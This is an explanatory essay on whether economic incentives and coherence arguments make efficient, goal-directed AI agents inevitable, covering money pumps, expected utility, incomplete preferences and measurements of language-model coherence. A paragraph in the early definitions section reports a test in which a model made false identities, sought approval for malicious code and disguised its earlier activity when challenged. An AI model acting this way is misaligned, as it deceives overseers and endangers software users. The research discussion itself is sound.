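# Do economic incentives make highly efficient, coherent AI agents inevitable once they can be built?

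## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective without a person approving each one. Some researchers and company founders believe that very capable agents are bound to appear once people know how to build them. They argue that an AI able to affect the world on a large scale must be efficient, that an efficient AI must be consistent in its choices, and that companies and states would gain so much money and power from such a system that one of them will build it, even if everyone else would prefer that it didn't.

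Different writers supply different parts of this. Assembled, the argument has four steps:

1. *Large effects require efficiency.* An AI that can change the world on a large scale has to make choices that onlookers cannot predictably improve on.
2. *Efficiency requires coherence.* To leave no such room for improvement, the AI's choices have to fit together, as if it were always maximising a single measure of value.
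3. *Markets and states reward such agents.* Companies and governments have a strong incentive to build or use them, meaning that they expect a gain in money, power or security after subtracting the costs and risks.
4. *Rewards of that size ensure that someone builds what is feasible.* Once such an agent is technically feasible (buildable with known methods and available resources), at least one company or government will go ahead.

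The steps on efficiency and coherence are about what a powerful AI would have to be like, while the steps on rewards and building are about what people do. Either half can fail without the other. If powerful AI turns out not to need coherence, companies may still deploy autonomous agents widely, though less consistent ones. If it does need coherence, governments might forbid it for that reason. Doubts about whether anyone will ever learn to build such systems don't affect the argument, which is only about what happens once someone can.

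The idea that capable AI will be coherent goes back at least to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued that self-improving systems would come to behave much like the rational agents of economics. He later considered the incentives of the people who build them. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of a missile-defence system, which its designer has every reason to optimise because mistakes could kill people. In the abstract of *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, he says that military and economic pressures are driving the development of autonomous systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Bagiński support the first step of the argument in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*. They hold that an AI powerful enough to matter to humanity's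 survival will have gone through strong and general optimisation, by its makers or by itself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) makes the incentive to build such systems a premise and assigns it a probability. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, make the boldest version of the claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue from the history of technology that full automation will come whatever anyone decides. Their essay ends with a recruitment notice, so they have a stake in readers agreeing.

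If the argument works, forecasters can use it to predict something about machines that nobody has designed yet. Anyone who knows that a system is coherent and knows its aims can work out a good deal about its behaviour without seeing its code. Omohundro derived the tendencies of such systems towards protecting themselves and gathering resources this way. The argument also matters in practice, because most campaigning for restraint would be a waste of effort if, as Barnett and colleagues conclude, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. Carlsmith points out that if planning agents turn out not to be uniquely useful, that would substantially reassure anyone who worries about losing control of them.

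### The terms, in one office

An AI is a tool if it supplies answers, predictions or plans and leaves the action to a person. For example, a firm's purchasing manager asks an AI for a purchase order for forty chairs. The AI fills in a supplier, a price and a delivery date, and the manager reads, corrects and sends the order.

Now suppose the manager gives an AI the purchasing account for a month and tells it to keep the office supplied as cheaply as possible. It compares suppliers, places orders, chases late deliveries and disputes a wrong invoice, and the manager checks the books at the end of the month. This AI is an agent. The same underlying model could do both jobs, and the difference is how much the firm lets it do without being asked. Autonomy is how much an agent does, and for how long, before a person must decide or check something. An AI that may spend up to $500 without asking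 has less autonomy than one that may spend any amount in the account.

Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere, so people often talk past one another. Carlsmith says a system does "agentic planning" when it uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries those plans out. Producing a plan on request is not enough, though a system that only answers questions can qualify if it forms and carries out plans to reach its answers. So the AI that drafts the chair order might use agentic planning to produce the draft and still be a tool as far as the firm is concerned.

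An agent is goal-directed if it tends to bring about certain outcomes across many different situations and adjusts when obstacles appear. For example, if the usual toner supplier goes bankrupt, a goal-directed agent might find another one, check that the cartridges fit and place the order earlier. Real systems already behave this way, sometimes in unwelcome ways. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a case disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute, from a cyber-security test of Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The model created several false identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

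Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an agent as efficient if an observer cannot predictably improve on its choices, given the agent's own aims. Efficiency in this sense is different from speed or low cost, and is always relative to an observer and a domain. If the manager can say in advance that the agent will overpay for paper by about 10%, the agent is not efficient relative to the manager at buying paper. If it overpays in some weeks and gets a bargain in others, and the manager cannot predict which, it may well be efficient. An efficient agent can therefore be wrong, as long as the observer could not have known in which direction. The entry compares efficient agents to share prices, whose monthly movements hardly anyone can reliably forecast, and to a chess program facing an ordinary player, who will never find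 a better move than the program's by studying the board.

This definition casts doubt on the claim that large effects require efficiency. Arbital says corporations are not efficient, because a company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive or corrects a mistake that outsiders had recognised for years. Yet corporations change the world on a large scale. A commenter on the same page said that this kind of efficiency is enough to produce many of the things people care about but is necessary for almost none of them. The claim can probably be kept in a weaker form, either by making it comparative (among rivals, the one with fewer correctable mistakes gets more done) or by limiting it to AI with far more influence than any company has had.

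Coherence is consistency among an agent's choices, in the strict sense that they fit the maximising of expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Expected utility is the average over an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Say that one chair supplier is certain to deliver on time, which the agent values at 100. A cheaper supplier has a 90% chance of delivering on time, valued at 120 because of the saving, and a 10% chance of being late, valued at −50. The expected utility of the cheaper supplier is

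0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × (−50) = 103,

so the agent should take the risk. An agent that put lateness at −200 would get 88 and should play safe, and it would be no less coherent. Coherence does not tell an agent what to value. It requires that one set of values can account for all of its choices, this week's and next week's.

An incoherent agent can make trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. If the purchasing agent will pay $50 to switch its cleaning contract from firm A to firm B, $50 to switch from B to C, and $50 to switch from C back to A, it can end up with the contract it started with and $150 less. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the same point with taxi rides between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose.

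An AI system can have autonomy, goal-directedness or coherence without having all three. A program that reorders the same forty items on the first of every month, unsupervised, has a lot of autonomy but almost no goal-directedness. If the toner supplier goes out of business, the program keeps sending it orders. An AI that looks for better prices and replans around every shortage is strongly goal-directed, but it has hardly any autonomy if a manager must sign each order. A formula that ranks three quotations by price and delivery time is perfectly coherent over that small set of choices, but it has no effect until somebody acts on the ranking.

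The most important case for the argument is an agent that has a lot of autonomy and a clear goal but isn't strictly coherent. Such an agent might keep the office supplied through strikes and bankruptcies, yet pay $30 for next-day delivery on Monday and refuse the same service at $20 on Thursday, though nothing relevant has changed. Human buyers are like this. As Arbital notes, experimenters can quite reliably elicit inconsistent preferences from people, but people still run purchasing departments and armies.

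Scholars who split agency into parts tend to leave out coherence. Fourie describes two such schemes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality; Dung uses goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Carlsmith leaves coherence out on purpose. His agentic planners need not maximise expected utility, and their objectives may be complicated or short-term, and may vary with circumstances. A reader can therefore accept his whole case for worrying about powerful agents and still reject the step from efficiency to coherence. Likewise, a boom in sales of autonomous agents would not show that the agents are coherent. It also would not show that nobody could have chosen otherwise, which is a separate claim.

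### Three readings of "inevitable"

That further claim hangs on the word "inevitable", which people use in at least three ways.

On the strongest reading, no law, treaty, boycott or change of heart would prevent highly capable, coherent agents from arriving. Barnett and colleagues similarly claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now".

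A more moderate reading is that the agents will arrive eventually, but people can still affect when they come and what they are like. The same essay shifts to this reading when it says that bans "only delay the inevitable" and allows that delaying or regulating a transformative technology may be possible. This concedes a lot. A delay of fifty years would matter enormously to everyone alive now. And if people can affect what the agents are like, they can affect how coherent they are. They could choose to build many limited agents with inconsistent habits, which step two rules out. This reading is also hard to test, since its defenders can describe any ban that has held so far as a delay. Barnett and his co-authors treat human cloning in roughly that way. They think its absence tells us little because only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

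The weakest reading is that such agents are likely unless many actors coordinate to stop them. This is a forecast about what happens by default, not a claim of inevitability, and it leaves room for restraint, meaning a decision to delay or forgo building, releasing or using a feasible technology despite an expected gain. Carlsmith is closest to this position. He thinks it 80% likely that there will be strong incentives to build the systems if they become feasible by 2070, but he also lists technologies that people have limited or given up when a simple reading of incentives would predict otherwise.

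An argument that supports the weakest reading can feel as if it supports the strongest, particularly when every step in it sounds plausible.

### How likely steps make an unlikely chain

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a reader considers each of the four steps 80% likely, judging each one on the assumption that the steps before it are true. The probability that all four hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

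So someone who finds every step likely should still think the argument is more likely to fail than to succeed. If each step has a 95% probability, the whole argument has a probability of about 81%, which is high but far from inevitable. Being 99% sure of the whole argument requires being about 99.7% sure of each step. A more modest forecast, that powerful autonomous agents will be built whether or not they are coherent, is more probable because it doesn't need the steps on efficiency and coherence. If the steps on rewards and building each have an 80% probability, that forecast has a probability of 64%.

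Carlsmith applied this method to six premises, running from feasibility to existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and multiplied these to get about 5%. He acknowledged that such products are unreliable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

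He also listed ways the method can mislead, which apply to the four steps here. When people judge a later step, they find it hard to imagine believing the earlier ones. A reader who doubts that anyone would build a dangerous agent should doubt it less after supposing that the rewards are gigantic, and will get too low a total if they forget to adjust. Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Yudkowsky has called this kind of mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The conclusion can also be true even if a step is false. For example, someone might build a highly coherent agent out of scientific curiosity, without expecting a great reward. So 41% is the probability that this particular argument succeeds, and the probability of its conclusion is at least that high.

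The last step needs only one builder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten companies and governments are able to build such an agent and that each has a 90% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one would probably build it. But real companies and governments watch each other, and a treaty or a frightening accident could change all their decisions at once. If their decisions were perfectly linked, the chance that all ten hold back would be 90%.

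## Does an effective AI have to be coherent?

The usual argument that an effective AI has to be coherent is that inconsistency costs money. Economists and philosophers illustrate this with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The purchasing agent that paid to cycle through three cleaning firms is an example.

In the simplest version, an agent owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay $1 each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. A seller offers it C, then B, then A, and it accepts all three, ending up with A again and $3 poorer.

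An agent that looks ahead can avoid this. As the philosopher Johan Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), such an agent reasons backwards from the last trade. It knows that whenever it holds B it will pay for A, so taking B means ending up with A and less money. It would rather keep C. So it pays $1 to swap A for C, which it prefers, and then refuses B.

Gustafsson's answer is to put the payment first. The seller announces three offers in advance and will leave as soon as the agent accepts one. He will first ask for $1 to go away and let the agent keep A. If it refuses, he will offer B for A, and if it refuses that, C for A. The agent could keep A for nothing by refusing all three, but it knows that it would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between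 A less $1 and B, and it prefers A by at least $1. So it pays the dollar, this time because it looks ahead. In a longer version, the agent pays over $1,000,000 to keep what it already had.

Gustafsson wants to know which preferences are rational, so it doesn't matter to him whether anyone will ever meet such a seller. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, but anyone who wants to predict what AI systems will be like does have to show that.

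### What the expected-utility theorem proves

An agent can avoid cycles and still not be coherent in the strict sense. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what else it takes. Their theorem concerns an agent that chooses among gambles, and it has four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
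- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, provided that the other 90% is the same in both gambles. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

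The theorem proves that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a way to give every outcome o a number u(o) such that the agent likes gamble X at least as much as gamble Y exactly when

Σ P(o in X) × u(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y) × u(o).

Here P is the probability of the outcome and Σ means a sum over all outcomes, so each side is an expected utility. An agent that breaks even one axiom has no such set of numbers. The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate this sum or to contain anything resembling a utility function, only that its choices match the ones the calculation would give.

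People famously violate independence. Most would take $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million, but most would also take a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a 90% chance of winning nothing added beforehand, so under independence, anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 10% chance of $1 million.

Arbital turns this into a money pump. A switch starts at a 10% chance of $1 million, and the player pays one cent to move it to a 9% chance of $5 million. A roll of a ten-sided die then eliminates the player with 90% probability. A player who survives now has a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another cent to move the switch back. That player has spent two cents to get what leaving the switch alone would have given them. A player who is eliminated wins nothing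 under either setting and still loses the first cent.

The theorem only connects the axioms to expected utility and doesn't cover losses like these. Showing that an agent will lose something by breaking an axiom takes a separate argument for each axiom, and those arguments vary considerably in quality.

### Designing a system to be consistent

Omohundro starts with the system's designers. In his missile-defence example, Israel's Iron Dome, each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 each. The incoming rockets may cost a few hundred dollars and are so inaccurate that many will land in empty fields. So the control system has to compare the expected damage with the $100,000 cost of preventing it. To use invented damage figures, a rocket with a 2% chance of doing $1 million of damage has an expected damage of $20,000, so the system should let it fall, but at a 40% chance the expected damage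 is $400,000 and the system should fire.

Now suppose the system is inconsistent. On Monday it fires at a rocket with an expected damage of $150,000. On Tuesday, when it can make only one more interception that week, it fires at a rocket with an expected damage of $200,000 and ignores one with an expected damage of $500,000. Switching Tuesday's target would prevent another $300,000 of expected damage with the same two missiles. This is a better argument for coherence than the money pump, because it shows that inconsistent priorities waste resources even when nobody is trying to exploit them.

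Omohundro writes the ideal choice as a formula. Slightly simplified, the rational action at time t is the A(t) that gives the largest value of

Σ U(S(1), …, S(N)) × P(S(1), …, S(N) | A(1), …, A(N)).

Time runs in steps from 1 to N, and t is the present step. S(1) is the system's sensory input at the first step and A(1) is the action it then takes, and so on up to S(N) and A(N). U is the utility of the whole sequence of inputs, and P is the probability of that sequence given all the system's actions. Σ sums over all possible future inputs. The formula assumes that the system will choose the best action at every later step.

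This calculation is infeasible for all but very small problems. If S is now the number of possible inputs at each step and A the number of possible actions, a straightforward calculation over N steps takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations. With ten inputs, ten actions and ten steps, that is 10 × 10^10 × 10^10, or 10^21. A computer that performs a billion operations a second would need about 32,000 years, and an eleventh step would multiply that time by 110.

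That is why Omohundro expects systems to be only approximately rational. He argues that the best design for a given amount of computing power changes as that power grows. It begins with fixed responses to stimuli, then adds simple learning, memory of particular events, deliberation, reasoning about its own reasoning and self-improvement, and finally reaches full rationality. He thinks sufficiently powerful approximations will already have the same drives as a fully rational system.

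It is less clear how far the missile example generalises. A missile's designers can express nearly everything that matters in a common unit, and they know roughly what good performance looks like. An AI that runs an office has to trade off price, noise, staff morale and whether the furniture matches. Nobody has specified how much each of these matters relative to the others, and the people it works for may disagree. Its designers still want it to avoid waste, but they can't easily tell which of its choices are inconsistent and which reflect a difference that somebody cares about.

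### What optimisation removes

Yudkowsky's version of the argument, on Arbital, requires some way of detecting particular losses, but not a designer who knows decision theory. A programmer sees that an AI has spent $150 on taxis only to end up where it started, and changes the code. A training process that rewards an AI for having money left over makes such circular trips rarer. An AI that can modify itself may notice the expense and fix the problem itself. If these pressures are strong enough to produce the fixes and general enough to cover every kind of waste, together they remove the inconsistencies without anyone aiming for coherence.

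Yudkowsky claims that people won't be able to predict large inconsistencies in an advanced AI, which is narrower than claiming that the AI will be coherent. Perfect consistency would take more computation than any real machine has. For instance, an AI might first give a mathematical statement a fairly low probability, then think of a useful intermediate result and give a higher probability to both being true. That breaks a rule of probability, since two things can't be more likely to be true together than either one alone, but an AI that learns by thinking will sometimes do it. Yudkowsky argues that if an inconsistency is simple enough for a person to foresee, the AI can find it too, and if it does real damage, it's worth removing.

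He also lists exceptions. Some inconsistencies may be too harmless to be worth even a tiny amount of computing to fix. Some kinds of training might reliably miss a particular flaw while still producing a very capable system. There might be an undiscovered theory of decision that is better than expected utility. And someone might get a powerful AI by running known algorithms with a lot of computing power and preventing the result from modifying itself or building other agents.

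Yudkowsky's confidence in the premise about optimisation is hard to establish. The current version of the entry that states it, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, has no figure, but readers discussing an earlier version quoted 75% from it. If they copied it correctly, that was his probability that an AI powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation, not that such an AI will be coherent. Someone who accepted the 75%, and was 80% sure that such optimisation makes an AI look coherent, would get only 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% from this argument. The argument also depends heavily on what counts as general. Standard route-finding methods are highly optimised, but only for finding the shortest route on a map.

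### Options that an agent does not rank

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the argument fails at completeness (*There are no coherence theorems*, 2023). Of the four axioms, completeness seems the safest to assume, because an agent has to choose something.

Thornley disputes the claim, which he finds throughout the AI safety literature, that theorems show any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own lights, than another it could have followed. He examines the theorems people cite and finds that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. Results about "Dutch books", which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The "complete class theorem" does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete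 and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he says overlooked both completeness and continuity.

An agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between two options, but it can't have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If a man is indifferent between two pots that each contain $10, he will take whichever one someone adds a dollar to. He has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album if he doesn't prefer either, and still doesn't when someone adds a dollar to the egg.

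Such gaps seem to make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose an agent owns the egg and a dealer offers to swap it for the album. The agent has no preference, so it might agree. The dealer then offers the egg back in return for the album and $1. The agent still has no preference when the difference is only $1, so it might agree again. It would then have paid $1 to get back the egg it started with.

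But this agent can refuse either swap without going against any of its preferences, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences had to go against one to avoid the loss. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. This policy always protects it. Once it has given up the egg, it won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. He shows that the policy never requires the agent to go against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

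Real buyers seldom know what offers are coming. An agent that turned down a good chair yesterday and finds only worse ones today could end up with no chair by following the policy. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule that handles this uncertainty by comparing whole plans, each of which specifies what to do in every contingency. The agent considers the plans it currently finds acceptable and picks any one that wasn't already strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. In the egg case, "swap and swap back for $1" is strictly worse than "keep the egg", so the agent never completes it. It may keep the egg or end up with the album. Petersen proves that nobody can force an agent that follows this rule into a sure loss, and that the agent won't bring one on itself or pass up a sure gain.

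Petersen is interested in this because of the problem of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Thornley has proposed giving such an AI preferential gaps in the right places, which wouldn't work as intended if every capable agent had to fill its gaps. One worry is that the agent will fill them anyway, and after enough choices might behave exactly like one with complete preferences. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it was free to choose the water, and it hasn't acquired a general preference for hay. Some gaps can close if the agent meets options it had never considered, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule merely makes the agent complete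 its preferences at the start.

Gustafsson defends completeness with a money-pump argument. He assumes that only the options an agent can still reach should affect whether its next choice is rational. Once the agent has swapped its egg for the album, it can no longer keep the egg for free, so it isn't irrational to accept when the dealer offers the egg back for $1. But making both swaps is irrational, because the agent pays for something it could have kept, so the first swap must be the mistake. Gustafsson also holds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will actually do later, so the first swap is a mistake even if the agent would have kept the album. From this he derives a general duty of precaution, which he uses in the money-pump argument.

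The dispute is therefore about whether an agent may take account of options it no longer has. Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule both require it to, and Gustafsson thinks that this is irrational. He may well be right, but a programmer can easily give an AI a record of the offers it has refused and have it check the record before each trade. The AI might then be irrational by Gustafsson's standard without losing any money.

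That is a serious problem for the claim that efficiency requires coherence. An observer who watches the agent swap the egg for the album and stop there can't suggest an improvement, since neither is better by the agent's own standards. So the agent can be efficient without complete preferences, and without them it can't be an expected-utility maximiser. Anyone who can build such an agent can presumably build a similar one with complete preferences, perhaps more simply. Companies may prefer to do that, but they wouldn't have to in order to make the agent effective.

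Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed Thornley's title in the comments. He offered a small theorem showing that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cyclic preferences. Thornley replied that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah agreed that no theorem meets all of Thornley's requirements, but he found the requirements odd because English descriptions of theorems always leave out some assumptions. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made a serious error.

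Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume completeness. Without that assumption, the best-supported requirement is that preferences not form cycles.

### Whether immunity is worth the price

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness works well enough for predicting how an AI will behave. He has more doubts about other axioms, beginning with continuity. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, though Gustafsson found something close to one. Suppose that an agent dreads an outcome so much that it will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, a 0.1% risk or even a 0.00001% risk. The agent gets a real reduction in risk each time, so it isn't certain to lose, though its choices may look foolish. Plenty of people would want an AI to treat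 the risk of a fatal accident in roughly this way.

Bales's larger doubt is whether highly capable AI would bother to make itself immune to money pumps. He points to company boards, many of which decide by majority vote even though companies are under heavy pressure to decide well. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for a warehouse. Alice ranks the options Hull, Leeds, York; Bob ranks them Leeds, York, Hull; and Carol ranks them York, Hull, Leeds. Leeds then beats York, York beats Hull, and Hull beats Leeds, each by two votes to one. The board has cyclic preferences even though each director's preferences are consistent. Companies still use voting despite this problem, presumably because hardly anyone exploits it or because voting has other benefits.

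Hardly anyone pumps money out of a board or an AI, because doing so requires knowing about the cycle, wanting to exploit it, and controlling the things the victim wants to trade. Bales thinks someone in that position usually has simpler methods. They could lie, as fraudsters do, or profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, as investors do. An AI that satisfied every axiom would still be vulnerable to both methods.

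Immunity also has drawbacks. Engineers who spend months making an AI's preferences consistent could have spent them teaching it to read a balance sheet. Checking for consistency uses computing power, for the same reason that Omohundro's formula does. Bales describes a stranger drawback for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that is the same except that it prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to exchange C for A. By the original AI's preferences, that is paying for a worse outcome. So even an AI that can rewrite itself may have a reason to keep its cyclic preferences.

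Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. The analogy with boards is imperfect, because a board meets once a month, while an AI may trade thousands of times a second with opponents who might have a copy of its code. Bales concedes that this could change the balance. He concentrates on deliberate exploitation, but inconsistency can waste resources without any exploiter, as the missile example shows. He accepts a weaker claim, that development will push advanced AI closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise have been, especially in situations it often meets and where exploitation is a real danger.

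### The agent that only twitches

Shah argued in 2018 that even if an AI satisfied all the axioms, an observer would still know nothing about how it would behave, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect maximiser of expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to making exactly the twitches it does make in each situation, and 0 to everything else.

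Behavior that looks like falling for a money pump may also be coherent. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Perhaps it wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. People often have preferences like this. For example, someone can pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home because they want to be in each place at a different time.

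So calling an agent coherent is only informative if there is some limit on what it can care about. Gustafsson's limit is to count two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. That works for judging whether an agent is rational, but a forecaster needs to know which differences a particular machine will in fact respond to. An office manager who sees the purchasing agent pay to switch between three cleaning firms and end up back with the first can call it incoherent because she knows she told it to care about a clean office and a low bill. Bales similarly argues that predictions about an expected-utility maximiser are useful only if somebody supplies information about its utility function, because the axioms don't provide any.

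Katja Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), thinks Shah's objection proves less than people suppose. She accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She thinks an agent's choices should be judged against its actual internal preferences, regardless of what preferences an observer could attribute to it.

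She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit and talk. The other couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. From outside, the cars look the same. But the couple who disagree have a reason to resolve it, and they will probably drive off eventually.

Her more practical example is an AI assistant that arranges a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for a membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for less than $5 would have bought. Somebody could invent a utility function that these choices maximise. But if the assistant wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards.

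Grace sees three ways a loss like that could lead to change. The assistant might notice the problem and correct itself, its makers might correct it or replace it with a version that does better, or it might lose ground to competitors that waste less. She guesses that an agent that will give anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a taste for some elaborate sequence of colours. It would then want much the same things as before and get more of them. Grace also expects more coherent agents to pursue their goals more forcefully, for the same reason that a company achieves less under three successive chief executives with different plans than it would under any one of them.

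In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah clarified that he objects only to the inference that an AI must have goals because it is intelligent. He agrees that an AI that already has goals of some kind faces pressure to pursue them more consistently. Grace distinguished an AI that is sometimes drawn towards certain outcomes from one that pursues them consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence arguments could help explain how an AI gets from the first condition to the second, but not how it comes to have goals in the first place. Shah believes there are good arguments for expecting goals, including economic ones, but they don't come from the theorems.

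Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was more skeptical. He compared expected utility to health points in video games. One can prove things about health points inside a game, and they have something to do with health, but a surgeon trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be lost. Similarly, Ngo thinks nobody yet knows what it means for a real machine to have the internal preferences that Grace's reply relies on. That is a fair complaint about her theory, but the owner would still have lost the $52 whichever theory turned out to be right.

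### How much pressure there is

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still get the gambles with the $1 million and the $5 million wrong. She adds that engineers have sometimes quickly achieved what took evolution ages, so the human record may be a poor guide to machines. The evidence from current systems is also mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites tests by Tak and colleagues in which language models widely violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but did substantially better when they reasoned at greater length.

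Still, the arguments give some idea of where the pressure should be strongest. If a trading agent loses one cent through inconsistency on each of ten million trades a year, it loses $100,000, and its owner will gladly pay an engineer $20,000 to fix it. The purchasing agent that paid $30 for next-day delivery on Monday and refused it at $20 on Thursday may waste $40 a year, which could go unnoticed and is too little to justify retraining it. If AI systems get better at finding and fixing each other's mistakes, the cost of repair will fall and smaller inconsistencies will become worth removing. But some inconsistencies, like leaving the egg and the album unranked, cost nothing, so there will be no reason to remove them however cheap repair becomes.

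The arguments suggest that people and competition will tend to remove inconsistencies that are costly, frequent and easy to spot, and will do so more thoroughly as AI systems become more capable. But the claim that efficiency requires coherence is too strong. Anyone planning for advanced AI can reasonably expect it not to pay $3 to end up where it began. It doesn't follow that the AI will have a single scale of value governing everything it does, which most predictions about the behavior of a perfectly coherent agent depend on.

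## Are more capable AI systems more coherent?

The answer depends on what researchers measure, because they use "coherence" to mean at least three things. Some check whether the preferences a model states are consistent with each other. Others check whether a model makes the same mistake each time it gets a question wrong, or whether an agent can stay on a long task until it is finished. A system can be coherent in some of these senses but not others. For example, a purchasing agent could stay on the task of finding new office space for three weeks and overestimate every rent by the same 10%, but still prefer building A to B, B to C and C to A.

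The argument for coherent agents assumes that agents have consistent preferences, because the expected-utility theorem is about preferences. It also assumes that those preferences guide what the agent does. If a system makes consistent mistakes or stays focused for a long time, that is at most indirect evidence that it meets these conditions.

### Fitting one scale of value to a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models many pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

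A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so they used a statistical model of noisy choice, called a Thurstonian model. It gives each outcome a utility that varies from one choice to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose that the parrot has an average utility of 1, a free coffee has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is 1, so the AI should pick the parrot about 84% of the time. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers held back, the AI's choices roughly follow one ranking.

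The fit improved as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability. Cycles became rarer, falling below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. The value a model gave to a gamble also moved closer to the average value of its prizes, as expected utility requires. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

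These results make it unlikely that the models were answering at random. But the test can't establish completeness, the axiom that Thornley disputes. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of it, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no way to leave two options unranked. Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always picks whichever option comes first look perfectly indifferent between the two.

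One of their own findings arguably points the other way. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. An agent that discounts exponentially takes the same percentage off for every month of delay. One that discounts hyperbolically takes off more for the first months than for later ones, as people tend to do. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and across models it fitted better as scale increased, while the exponential curve fitted worse. (The researchers left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.)

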